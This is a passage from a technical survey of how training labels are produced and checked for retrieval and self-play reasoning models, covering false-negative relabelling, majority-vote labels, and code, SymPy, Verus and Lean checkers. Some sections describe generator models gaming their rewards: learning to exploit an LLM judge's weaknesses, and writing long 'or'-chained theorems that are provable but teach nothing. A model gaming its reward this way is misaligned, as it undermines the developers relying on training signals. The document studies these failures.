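Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used language models to judge which negatives were correct answers. They started with a public collection of 1.6 million training queries from 15 datasets. Dropping eight of the datasets raised the average score on 14 test sets from 51.9 to 52.9, although they had used scores on the same test sets to choose which datasets to keep. They then looked for false negatives in the remaining 680,000 queries.

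The cascade has two stages:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, reads a query, its known answer and up to 25 negatives. It explains whether each negative is relevant, which requires the passage to contain every necessary part of the known answer. It then judges whether each relevant passage is better than, equal to or worse than the known answer.
2. If GPT-4o-mini finds any relevant negatives, GPT-4o, which cost about eight times as much, repeats the procedure for that query. Its verdict is final.

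The second model receives only the queries that the first one flagged, so it can correct false alarms but not queries where the first model missed every false negative. The relabelled data excludes queries with more than seven detected false negatives, such as "what color is amber urine?", because they are probably ambiguous.

The table shows the share of queries with at least one false negative, calculated from the published counts.

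| Dataset | Training queries | Flagged by GPT-4o-mini | Confirmed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 81% | 67% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need two passages) | 84,516 | 13% | 6% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 55% | 33% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 29,096 | 27% | 12% |
| SciDocsRR (scientific papers) | 12,655 | 16% | 3% |
| FiQA-2018 (finance) | 5,500 | 66% | 33% |

Thakur and colleagues give the MS MARCO share as 56% in their text, but this does not match their counts. They did not check the seventh dataset, ArguAna, because its task is to find counterarguments rather than answers.

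These are percentages of queries, and the percentage of individual negatives that are wrong is much smaller. In 58% of the affected queries, the cascade found only one false negative, which is 4% of the negatives for a typical MS MARCO query with 25. But that one can matter more than the other 24 together, because the contrastive loss gives the most weight to the passages most similar to the query.

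### Discard or relabel

Thakur and colleagues compared three ways of treating the false negatives that GPT-4o confirmed: dropping the whole query, removing only the false negatives, or relabeling them as additional answers. They trained two search models, the small E5 and the much larger Qwen2.5-7B, and measured nDCG@10 on the BEIR and AIR-Bench benchmarks. Seven of the 16 BEIR test sets come from domains that the training data did not cover.

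| Treatment | E5, all 16 BEIR sets | E5, seven unfamiliar sets | E5, AIR-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 BEIR sets | Qwen2.5-7B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 42.5 | 36.8 | 50.4 | 34.8 |
| Drop the query | 50.6 | 42.3 | 36.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Remove the false negatives | 51.1 | 43.1 | 37.4 | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| Relabel them as answers | 51.5 | 44.5 | 38.6 | 51.8 | 36.5 |

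Relabelling false negatives as positives gave the best average in every column. Removing them helped E5 a little and Qwen2.5-7B not at all. Removal only stops training from pushing a correct passage away from the query, while relabelling also pulls that passage towards it, so most of the benefit came from the additional correct answers. The experiment does not show that false negatives had done much damage in this collection, and it found no effect like the 7-point drop in RocketQA.

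Dropping whole queries removed about half of the training data, including many correct labels, but lowered E5's average by only 0.2 points. The dropped queries may have contributed little in their original form, or the remaining 320,000 may have been nearly enough to reach the same average.

The gains were also uneven. On the nine BEIR sets closer to the training data, relabelling lowered E5's average score from 57.3 to 57.0 but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 55.4 to 56.7. Test sets, like training sets, can leave correct answers unlabelled. A model gets no credit for finding those answers, so the scores may understate the benefit.

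### How far to trust the relabelling

Three people judged 670 pairs of queries and negatives without seeing the models' verdicts. Their agreement with the models, measured by Cohen's kappa (on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa), was modest, at 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.39 for GPT-4o. The pairs came only from queries in which the cascade had found a false negative, so the check does not show how many affected queries the cascade missed.

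Some of the errors were obvious. One query asked which was a food magazine, Latin Mass Magazine or Saveur, and the cascade accepted a passage about a third magazine, Food & Wine, as an answer. In other cases, the passage was only partly relevant or the query was too vague to have a single answer.

Sometimes the known answer was wrong. For a question about when the leading professional ice hockey league was founded, a passage labelled as correct gave the founding date of a single team (1997), while a passage labelled as a negative gave the league's actual founding date (1917). The cascade can't fix such labels because its instructions present the known answer as already validated.

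Thakur and colleagues also tested how well six existing cross-encoders could identify the false negatives that the cascade had found. The best scores were 64% on HotpotQA and 53% on FiQA-2018. The researchers suspect that the cross-encoders had been trained on data with false negatives, which would also be a weakness of the RocketQA filter. But the test treated the cascade's labels as correct, so some of the disagreements may be the cascade's mistakes.

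*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the GPT models with an openly available one, Qwen3-32B, and adds a category for doubtful cases. The model first copies the text in each passage that best answers the query, if there is any, and then ranks these extracts. *ARHN* relabels a negative as an additional answer if its extract ranks above the known answer's, removes it from the training data if its extract ranks lower, and keeps it as a negative if it has no extract.

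With E5 and the same seven datasets, this raised the BEIR average from 50.8 to 52.1, compared with 51.5 for the earlier cascade. Discarding the doubtful passages without relabelling any gave 51.0. Choi and colleagues report 51.1 for relabelling alone, but their scores on all 16 test sets are identical to those Thakur and colleagues had published for a different treatment, removing the negatives flagged by GPT-4o-mini. This looks like a copying error. The evidence for combining the two steps is better with a second search model, which scored 54.6 with no treatment, 54.7 with discarding, 55.1 with relabelling and 55.4 with both.

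When Choi and colleagues used a weaker checker, the smaller Qwen3-8B, E5's average fell to 50.1, below its score with no treatment. Out of ten negatives per query, Qwen3-8B relabelled 3.1 and discarded 3.9 on average, compared with 1.6 and 2.2 for Qwen3-32B. Yet the two models' agreement with people differed only moderately, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.37 on a sample of 500 pairs. A developer who looked only at agreement could easily have missed that the smaller model did harm while the larger one helped.

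### Writing negatives instead of finding them

A language model can also be told to write a passage that does not answer the query. The label then comes from the instruction, as in Constitutional Classifiers. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) gives GPT-5 a query, its answer and a mined negative, and asks for a new passage that stays close to the topic but is irrelevant or contradicts the answer.

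Zhang and colleagues found that negatives written by a language model can ruin a search model even when their labels are right. They trained a search model on four datasets, using BM25 to mine the ordinary negatives. The average nDCG@10 was 1.7 with only written negatives, compared with 64.7 with only mined ones. Adding three written negatives to 15 mined ones lowered the score on three of the four datasets. The search model had learned to recognise the language model's style, so it could reject the written passages without judging their relevance. Early in training, each written negative had 1.3 times the weight of a mined one in the loss, but by the end it had less than a hundredth of a mined one's weight.

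The proposed remedy, CausalNeg, has the language model list what a passage must contain to answer the query and then write one that fails exactly one requirement, for example by describing events from 2017 when the query asks about 2019. The language model also imitates the style of real passages from the collection, and an extra loss term discourages the search model from scoring written negatives differently from mined ones. This raised the average to 66.6, 1.9 points higher than with mined negatives alone. The labels can still be wrong if the language model lists a requirement that isn't in the query, because a passage that fails it may be a correct answer.

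## Self-generated mathematics problems labelled by majority vote

When a model writes its own mathematics problems, there are no known answers to use as labels. One workaround is to have the model attempt each problem several times and use its most common answer as the label. This requires no human work, and the label is often right, because correct attempts all give the same answer while mistakes tend to differ. On hard problems, however, the model may make the same mistake in many attempts, and training on that answer then teaches it to repeat the mistake.

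### One round of R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, describe a loop that starts with a single language model and no problems at all. One copy of the model is the generator and another is the target model. Each round has three stages:

1. The generator writes problems, and the target model answers each one ten times. Over five training steps, the generator earns the most for problems on which half of the answers agree.
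2. The retrained generator writes 8,000 new problems. The target model again answers each ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The loop keeps a problem only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
3. The target model trains on these problems for 15 steps with group-relative scoring, using the labels as the answer key.

The generator's reward for a problem is

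reward = max(0, 1 − 2|*p* − ½| − *r*)

Here *p* is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, and *r* is the share of the current batch made up of the problem and others with similar wording. Ignoring *r*, a problem scores 1 if five answers match, 0.6 if three or seven do, and 0 if all ten do.

Huang and colleagues justify the target of one half by citing an earlier result that the gap between the current model and the best possible one is at least *p*(1 − *p*)/(2*β*²), where *β* is a constant of the training method. This lower bound is largest when *p* is ½, so the model should learn the most from such problems. But *p* measures agreement with the majority vote, so the bound describes how much the model can still learn about matching the labels, whether or not they are correct.

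The filter has a similar weakness. It drops problems with widely scattered answers, which are often ambiguous or badly posed, but it also drops those with eight or more matching answers, whose labels are usually the most reliable.

### How the correct answer loses the vote

Suppose the generator produces the problem "How many diagonals does a regular octagon have?" Each of the eight corners is joined by diagonals to five others, and this counts every diagonal twice, so the answer is 8 × 5 / 2 = 20. The target model makes eight attempts. Three give 20, four leave out the division by 2 and give 40, and one includes the sides and gives 28.

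The label is therefore 40. Since four of the eight answers match it, *p* is ½, and the generator earns the highest possible reward for a problem with a wrong label. If the attempts split the same way during training, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Each answer of 40 gets an advantage of +1 and each answer of 20 gets −1, so the update makes the mistake more likely.

A wrong majority-vote label is always an answer that the model itself gives, whereas the model's attempts seldom match a wrong answer key from another source. R-Zero keeps a problem only if at least three of the model's ten attempts match its label, so training can reinforce nearly every wrong label that passes the filter.

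More attempts would not necessarily help. If the model answers 40 half the time and 20 three-eighths of the time, extra attempts only make 40 more certain to win. The correct answer can win with 30% of the attempts if the wrong answers differ from one another, but lose with 45% if the other attempts all give the same wrong answer. As problems get harder, the correct answer becomes less common and a shared wrong answer is more likely to outnumber it.

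A better target model does not solve this, because the generator adapts to it. Once the model answers a type of problem consistently, the generator receives less reward for that type and shifts to harder ones. The decline also doesn't show up in the agreement rate, because the filter keeps it between 30% and 70% in every round.

### Label accuracy from round to round

Huang and colleagues checked the labels against answers from stronger models. They compared 200 labels per round with GPT-4o's answers, and later compared another sample with Gemini's. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, beside its average score on seven mathematics tests, which was 42.6 before training.

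| Round | Labels that matched GPT-4o | Labels that matched Gemini | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not tested | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The references can also be wrong, and they differ by 14 points in the third round, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but both show a steep decline. The problems did get harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the target model from the first round solved 59% of that round's problems but only 47% of the third round's. According to VentureBeat, Huang acknowledged that falling label quality is a fundamental problem for models that train themselves, and called R-Zero a proof of concept.

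Voting improved on single answers. The untrained model's answers matched GPT-4o's on 48% of the first-round problems, while 79% of the consensus labels did. Scores also rose for three rounds, even though, if Gemini's answers are right, about half of the labels were wrong by the third. In the main comparison, R-Zero averaged 49.9, the same model trained on a standard set of human-labelled problems averaged 50.6, and Absolute Zero, which gets its answers by running code, averaged 46.4.

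It is less clear that wrong labels caused the drop in the fourth round. Huang and colleagues also trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and in each round the accuracy of their labels was within four points of the larger model's. The smallest model's score peaked after one round, when 70.6% of its labels were right, but the largest model kept improving until 48.8% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues conclude that label noise is not the only cause and may not be the main one. They suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its biases. The comparison rules out a single level of noise at which every model starts to decline, but a small model may tolerate fewer wrong labels.

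Another experiment links poorer labels with poorer results. When a single model both wrote and solved the problems, only 63.4% of its labels matched Gemini's answers in the first round, and that share fell to 32.6% in the third. The model's score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and then fell. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

### Votes compared with known answers

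Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Tempo-Zero*, could check votes against answers from a program rather than another model. Their system trains models to answer questions about simple animated videos, such as billiards or a shell game. The program that produces each video also records every event in it, so it can supply the correct answer. The system then recomputes the answer from the frames the model receives, to make sure it can be determined from those frames.

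The models trained on these answers, not on majority votes. But the models attempted each question eight times, so Zhu and colleagues could work out which label a vote would have given. They did this for 7,420 sets of eight attempts by two models, one with four billion parameters and one with eight billion. The shares in the first and last rows of the table follow from their published figures.

| Result of the vote | 4B model | 8B model | Both |
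|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 35.9% | 41.4% | 38.7% |
| Tie, so no label | 7.2% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| Wrong label, but at least one attempt was correct | 23.2% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| Wrong label, and all eight attempts agreed on it | 21.3% | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| Wrong label, and the attempts differed but none was correct | 12.3% | 10.6% | 11.4% |

In total, voting would have given a wrong label to 52.5% of the sets. In half of those cases, at least one attempt was correct, so a checker that could identify it would have given the right label. In one shell-game example, two of the eight attempts were correct but were outvoted. In the other half, no attempt was correct, so no method of choosing among them could have produced the right label.

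Unanimous mistakes are the hardest to detect because a filter based on agreement cannot distinguish them from unanimous correct answers. R-Zero's filter discards both, so the model does not train on the mistake but does not correct it either, whereas a filter that requires full agreement accepts both. The larger model made far fewer unanimous mistakes, but its correct answers were outvoted more often, so its total share of wrong labels was only about nine percentage points lower.

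These rates do not apply directly to mathematics. Most of the questions had four to six options, so wrong answers coincided more often than they would if the model could give any number. The questions were also hard for these models. On a separate set, the larger model's accuracy was 25.9% before training and 42.8% after. Zhu and colleagues did not train a model on the voted labels, so their comparison shows how many labels would have been wrong but not how much they would have harmed training.

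### Starting with easy problems

One way developers of similar systems have tried to keep consensus labels useful is to start with easy problems that have known answers and add harder ones as the model improves. EasyRL, described in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), does this with existing problems instead of generating new ones. It uses 2,000 easy problems with answers and 18,000 harder ones without.

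The model first trains on the 2,000 easy problems, then answers each harder one twice. If the two answers match, that answer becomes the label. For 30% of the problems on which the answers differ, the model reviews its two answers and either chooses one or solves the problem again. The remaining problems carry over to the next round. In every round, the model trains on the newly labelled problems and the easy ones.

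Yu and colleagues measured label accuracy in two ways. In each round, they had the current model label the whole set of harder problems from scratch. They also checked the labels on problems left over from earlier rounds, which the system adds to training. The two sets are the same in the first round. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Round | 1.5B model: all harder problems | 1.5B model: newly added | 1.5B model: score | 7B model: all harder problems | 7B model: newly added | 7B model: score |
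|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.9% | 31.9% | 37.1 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 45.3 |
| 2 | 37.1% | 24.7% | 38.6 | 46.0% | 29.5% | 46.6 |
| 3 | 38.3% | 13.8% | 40.3 | 46.5% | 14.1% | 50.6 |

The models became better at labelling the full set of problems, as intended. But the system adds the problems with the clearest answers first, so by the third round only about one in seven new labels was correct.

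The scores may have kept rising because there were also fewer new problems each round. In the third round, the larger model trained on 1,055 of them and the 2,000 easy ones. If all the easy labels were right, about 70% of its training labels were correct, up from 53% in the first round. For the smaller model, the correct share rose from 46% to 54%. Two further rounds with the smaller model brought no lasting gain (40.4, then 39.5), which Yu and colleagues attribute to accumulated label noise.

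Requiring four matching answers instead of two lowered the share of correct first-round labels from 31.9% to 28.2%. The stricter test reduced the number of problems with matching answers from about 3,000 to 1,300, but the system still took 30% of the problems whose answers didn't match, so doubtful labels made up more of the total.

EasyRL's final scores were slightly higher than those of models trained on all 20,000 problems with correct answers (40.3 against 39.5 for the smaller model and 50.6 against 49.5 for the larger). The larger model's lead depends on two extra correct answers on AIME24, a competition test with only 30 problems.

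### Adding human examples

R-Few, a system from some of R-Zero's developers, adds a small share of data from outside the generator. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) use 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web, which they treat as human-labelled. The generator sees up to five of these examples before it writes a problem, and the target model also trains on them. R-Few keeps R-Zero's majority-vote labels for generated problems and its reward for the generator.

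An eight-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7 on nine tests after R-Zero, 55.1 after R-Few with 1% of the examples, and 56.7 with 5%. A model trained on the whole collection scored 56.0. A four-billion-parameter model scored 50.7 with 5% of the examples, well below the 54.3 from the full collection.

Yu and colleagues do not report how many of R-Few's labels were correct. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the generated questions, but used its answers only to measure difficulty, which they defined as the share of questions an untrained model got wrong. Comparing those answers with the majority votes would have shown how accurate the labels were.

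They also measured the length and variety of the questions. In R-Zero, the variety of word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 on their scale during the first 50 training steps, then recovered mainly because the questions had become very long. R-Few's questions kept a stable length and variety. These results support the view that R-Zero declines partly because its problems become repetitive and long-winded. They do not show that human examples improve consensus labels, and some of R-Few's gain may come simply from training on the examples.

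### Training a judge alongside the model

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a judge, a third model that scores each answer. The system can therefore train on tasks without a single correct answer, such as writing an email or planning a trip. Its instructions call for mathematics or logic in only about one task in six. The generator gets a higher reward when the judge gives the target model's answers low scores, so a judge that undervalues good answers would reward the generator just as a wrong label does.

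Chu and colleagues retrain the judge in every round on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it:

- The target model's answer should be better than the generator's, because only the target model trains to answer the tasks.
- An answer that the system assembles from solutions to smaller subtasks should be better than one the target model writes in a single attempt.

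The judge is trained to score the supposedly better answer higher. The labels don't depend on the judge's scores, which should keep it from reinforcing its own mistakes.

To test the labels, Chu and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, pick the better answer in each pair. In the first round, its choices matched 87.9% of the labels that favoured the target model over the generator, but 21.1% of those that favoured the assembled answers. The target model could not yet solve the subtasks reliably. The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of label, so about 55% of its first-round labels were right by this test, little better than chance. Agreement with the labels favouring assembled answers passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%, while agreement with the other kind fell to about 66%.

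Despite the poor start, the judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% on RM-Bench, a separate test of how well such models recognise the better of two answers. It gained most, from 85.1% to 89.9%, on pairs in which the worse answer had the more polished style. The target model's scores rose for all ten rounds, whereas R-Zero's peaked after two rounds in the same comparison.

The judge in J-Zero, however, was an existing model that already specialised in scoring answers, and this accounts for much of J-Zero's advantage over R-Zero. On tasks with checkable answers, J-Zero averaged 54.4 and R-Zero 49.6, but J-Zero with a fixed judge still reached 52.7. Retraining the judge mattered more on open-ended tasks, where it raised the average from 16.4 to 20.8.

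## Self-generated problems accepted only by an independent checker

In R-Zero, the target model's attempts determine both a problem's stored answer and its difficulty. An independent checker separates the two by judging the problem and its answer without looking at the attempts. The checker can be nearly exact when a computer can verify the answer by differentiating a formula, running a program or checking a formal proof. For other problems, developers have to rely on another language model.

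### A reward that invalid problems cannot earn

In the system that Lai and colleagues call VHG (verifier-backed hard problem generation), the generator writes a problem together with its answer. Its reward is

*R* = 1[accepted] × (1 − success rate)

The first factor is 1 if the checker accepts the pair and 0 otherwise. If the target model solves an accepted problem in two of ten attempts, the generator's reward is 0.8. The reward for a rejected pair is 0, however often the target model fails.

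The main experiment uses indefinite integrals. Integrating a function *f* means finding a function *F* whose derivative is *f*. This can take ingenuity, while differentiating *F* only requires following fixed rules, so an answer is much easier to check than to find. The generator uses the same asymmetry to write problems, by modifying a known function and differentiating the result.

In one example, the generator starts from −1/*x*. Multiplying this by sin(ln *x*) gives *F*(*x*) = −sin(ln *x*)/*x* for positive *x*, and the problem is to integrate

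*f*(*x*) = (sin(ln *x*) − cos(ln *x*))/*x*²

The checker uses SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, to differentiate the proposed answer:

*F*′(*x*) = −[*x* · cos(ln *x*)/*x* − sin(ln *x*)]/*x*² = (sin(ln *x*) − cos(ln *x*))/*x*²

The derivative of *F* equals *f*, so the checker accepts the pair. If the generator had dropped the minus sign from *F*, the derivative would have been −*f* and the checker would have rejected the pair. The target model plays no part in the check, so an error it shares with the generator cannot make the checker accept a wrong answer.

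*Survive or Collapse* (2026), an analysis of self-play on coding tasks, distinguishes the gate that admits tasks to the training pool from the rewards used to train the two models. VHG's checker controls both the gate and the generator's reward.

### Valid problems first, hard problems later

Before this training, the generator learned from a small set of examples written by another language model, but only 30.6% of its first pairs were valid. After 50 training steps, 65.2% were valid, and the target model's success rate on the valid problems had risen from 36.2% to 42.0%, so the generator had learned to write valid problems but not harder ones. By step 200, 75.5% were valid and the success rate had fallen to 17.6%. The share of problems that were both valid and hard (solved in at most 30% of attempts) rose from 27.5% of the output at step 50 to 58.5% at step 200.

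The reward formula helps explain this order. The generator's average reward is the valid share multiplied by the target model's failure rate on valid problems. At the start, raising the valid share by one percentage point added 0.0064 to the average reward, while lowering the target model's success rate by one point added 0.0031. By step 50, the two changes added about the same amount.

The table shows how often a model with four billion parameters was correct on a single attempt. The competition and qualifier problems come from a university integration contest, and the stress test uses problems from textbooks and websites.

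| Training | Competition | Qualifier | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.8% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| The same, with the generator's starting examples | 42.9% | 66.6% | 57.4% |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 30.5% | 62.0% | 51.0% |
| VHG, one round | 45.4% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| VHG, three rounds | 51.0% | 74.6% | 67.8% |

R-Zero did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tests, and VHG did better. However, Lai and colleagues compared R-Zero and VHG as complete systems that differ in more than the checker, so the gap doesn't measure the checker's value alone. They also trained each round only once and did not equalise the total computation. Most of VHG's improvement came in the first round, which raised the score on the combined tests by 20.0 points, while the next two rounds added 2.9 and 0.8 points.

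### Keeping problems that no attempt solves

When every attempt at a valid problem is wrong, R-Zero either discards the problem or keeps it with a wrong label. VHG can keep the problem with its correct answer because the generator supplies the answer and the checker confirms it by differentiation. Valid problems that the target model never solved made up 4.6% of the generator's output in the first round, 7.0% in the second and 8.7% in the third.

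These problems earn the generator its highest reward, but the target model trains on them only once a later version can sometimes solve them. Lai and colleagues gave 500 of them from each round to models with up to 32 billion parameters and found them still challenging. A small model can write problems that are hard for a much larger one because it works backwards from the answer.

### A language model as the checker

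No program can check every kind of mathematics problem, so VHG uses a language model as the judge for general mathematics. A simple program first rejects malformed output, missing or multiple final answers, and near-copies of the seed problem the generator started from. The judge then reads the problem and its full solution, and decides whether the problem is well posed and related to the seed without merely copying it, whether the solution is correct, and whether the final answer is complete.

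DeepSeek V3.2 judges the pairs while the generator trains, and GPT-5.4 checks the problems again before the target model trains on them. The second check matters because the generator may have learned to exploit the first judge's weaknesses.

After one round of VHG, the target model's overall score on eight mathematics tests rose from 56.8% to 69.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 67.6% and R-Zero at best 66.2%. VHG led ordinary reinforcement learning by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points after the first round on integrals. The judge's mistakes may be one reason for the smaller lead, but Lai and colleagues did not measure how often the judge was wrong. They acknowledge that it can accept subtle errors, problems with missing information and output that exploits the reward, and they claim exact validity only for the integrals.

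One of their hard examples also shows that a low success rate is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The seed problem is to find tan((*A* − *B*)/2) · tan(*C*/2) from two equations about the angles of a triangle. The generated version adds that sides *a* and *b* are in the ratio 13 to 15. By the law of tangents, the expression equals (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), so the ratio alone gives the answer, −1/14. The addition should have made the problem easier, yet none of the untrained model's sampled attempts solved it. The judge had instructions not to consider whether the new problem was harder than the seed.

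### Answers computed by running code

A checker can also produce the answer itself. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have a single model write short programs and then solve puzzles about them. Python runs each program, and the result becomes the label. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and the input is [1, 2]. Python returns [2, 4], which can be used in three kinds of task:

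- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Python runs the program on the proposed input, so any input that works counts as correct.
- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. Python tests it on the example pairs, including some that the model has not seen.

Chauhan and colleagues showed that running a model's own program gives a wrong answer key when the program is based on a misreading of a written task. The first two kinds of task avoid this problem because they have no written description. They concern only what the program does, which Python determines by running it.

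The third kind has weaker guarantees because a program can pass a limited set of tests and still be wrong on other inputs. The system also does not check the description, so the description may not match the examples.

Before accepting a task, the system confirms that the program runs without errors, returns something and uses no forbidden packages. It also runs the program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, because a program that behaves randomly has no single correct output. Two runs are a weak test, since a program that returns an unusual output one time in ten would pass 82% of the time.

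Unlike VHG, Absolute Zero gives the generator no reward when every attempt at a task fails. This removes the incentive to write impossible tasks, but also the incentive to write valid tasks that the model cannot yet solve.

Without any human-written problems, the system raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. Zhao and colleagues also tried training a general-purpose model only to solve tasks, while still using its latest version to write them. It averaged 45.4, compared with 46.8 when it was trained to do both, so most of the benefit did not depend on rewarding the generator.

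### Programs proved to meet a specification

Unlike tests, which cover only some inputs, formal verification covers all of them. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses Verus, a tool that formally verifies Rust programs. The generator writes a specification, a mathematical statement of which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. The target model writes a program and the supporting proof steps. If Verus accepts them, the program meets the specification for every allowed input, provided Verus and the software it depends on work correctly.

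Wilf and colleagues illustrate the difference between a test and a specification with a program that should recognise prime numbers. If the only test is whether it returns "true" for 3, a program that returns "true" for 3 and "false" for everything else will pass. A correct specification would rule that program out.

This kind of checker is sound, meaning that every program it accepts meets the specification, but not complete, meaning that it rejects some programs that meet the specification. No general method for analysing programs can be both. A correct program may fail because the model left out a proof step that Verus needs, and group-relative scoring would then penalise the program. Wilf and colleagues therefore train the target model only on accepted programs.

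They also measured results without the check. The table shows the share of single attempts that passed Verus on three sets of programming problems. The specifications in the first set were also the starting point for training.

| Training | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Generator not told how hard its examples were | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
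| Generator always given the same examples | 55.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% |
| Training on all programs, checked or not | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| No new specifications, only the original ones | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |

Removing the check did far more harm than either change to the generator. Without it, the model was about as good as one trained on the original specifications alone, or worse. Many of the unchecked solutions were probably wrong, because in the full system an average of 55% of attempts passed on specifications meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard. The experiment therefore shows the effect of removing a filter that rejects roughly half of the data, and a few wrong solutions might do much less damage.

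Verus also screens the specifications, but only checks that they are well formed. For this check, the system replaces the program with a placeholder that Verus accepts without proof. About 48% of the distinct specifications passed. A specification that no program could meet, such as one requiring a number to be both above and below zero, can pass this screen. It wastes attempts at solving it but adds no wrong solutions to the training data, because Verus will reject every program written for it.

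### Theorems checked in Lean

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, apply the same idea to theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They begin with 3,323 target theorems. For each one the target model has not yet proved, the generator writes a related but simpler theorem as a stepping stone. The target model makes eight attempts at every theorem, and Lean checks each proof.

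The generator does not need to supply an answer, because an accepted proof establishes that the theorem follows from its premises. A false theorem with consistent premises will never have an accepted proof, so the generator gets no reward for it and the target model does not train on it. But when every attempt fails, the theorem could be either false or just too hard to prove.

This matters for the targets, because software had translated most of them from ordinary mathematical writing and some translations were faulty. Bailey and colleagues had a model try to prove the negation of each candidate theorem. If it succeeded, the original was false and they removed it. They then took a random sample of 5,000 and removed any others that GPT-5 mini identified as impossible to prove, which left the 3,323.

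After 200 rounds, the seven-billion-parameter target model had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each theorem.

### Correct solutions to the wrong problem

A formal checker compares a program or proof with a formal statement but does not check that the statement expresses what its author meant. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. In one of the study's datasets, every specification that the researchers labelled defective still passed verification.

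Contradictory premises make any statement provable, even a meaningless one. For example, if a specification allows only inputs that are both positive and negative, no such input exists, so every program meets the specification. The same applies to theorems in Lean. In the instructions for their filter, Bailey and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to count theorems with contradictory premises as solvable.

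*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes such a case in a formula about Fresnel integrals. A language model had translated the Lean version back into ordinary language, and the Lean version passed as faithful when this translation was compared with the original. Reviewers of the proof later found that two of its premises contradicted each other. The researchers now replace a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary, meaningless one and run the proof again. If Lean still accepts it, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the premises are contradictory. They warn that none of their checks is perfect.

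Small notation errors can also change a specification's meaning. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited Lean specifications for programming tasks and found 15 problems where the specification used "and" instead of "if … then". For example, to require that every number in a list be positive, a specification should state that for every position, if it is in the list, then the number there is positive. With "and", the specification requires every possible position to be in the list and have a positive number. No finite list satisfies this, so the checker would reject every program. In another 12 problems, missing brackets changed how the parts of a statement were grouped, which can make a requirement so weak that any program meets it.

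A faulty specification creates a mislabelled example if it was supposed to express a written requirement. When a program that returns an empty list passes, the checker has marked a wrong answer as right. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, the generator writes the specification directly and the target model never sees a requirement in ordinary language, so the empty list is a correct answer to a poor problem. Training on it teaches the model nothing false about programs, but may teach it to look for trivial solutions.

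*claimcheck* tries to catch these errors by having a language model describe a specification in plain English without seeing the original requirement, so the model cannot fill in what the specification ought to say. This addresses a weakness of exact checkers but reintroduces the risk that a language model makes a mistake.

### Valid problems that teach nothing

Even a valid problem with the intended meaning can be useless for training. Bailey and colleagues found this when they rewarded the generator only for theorems that the target model could occasionally prove. After about four million attempts at proofs and theorems, the generator began to write long conclusions that joined many alternatives with "or". Such conclusions eventually made up more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the target theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times as long as those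 in the targets.

An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so adding alternatives probably helped the generator make theorems that were provable but confusing. The target model had more solvable theorems to train on than before, yet it proved fewer of the targets.

To prevent this, a third model, the Guide, scores each new theorem:

Guide score = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

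Relevance to the target is scored from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion is scored from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. The system multiplies the score by a reward for difficulty, which is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch.

With the Guide, the generator's theorems stayed about the same length as the targets. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the target model would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is small, and the estimates vary by about 1.1 points, but the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training.

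The Guide is a language model and can misjudge a theorem, but its mistakes do less harm than those of the judge in VHG because Lean still checks every proof. A bad score can lead the generator to produce more unhelpful theorems, but it cannot add an invalid proof to the training data.

### The case that a capable generator will stop teaching

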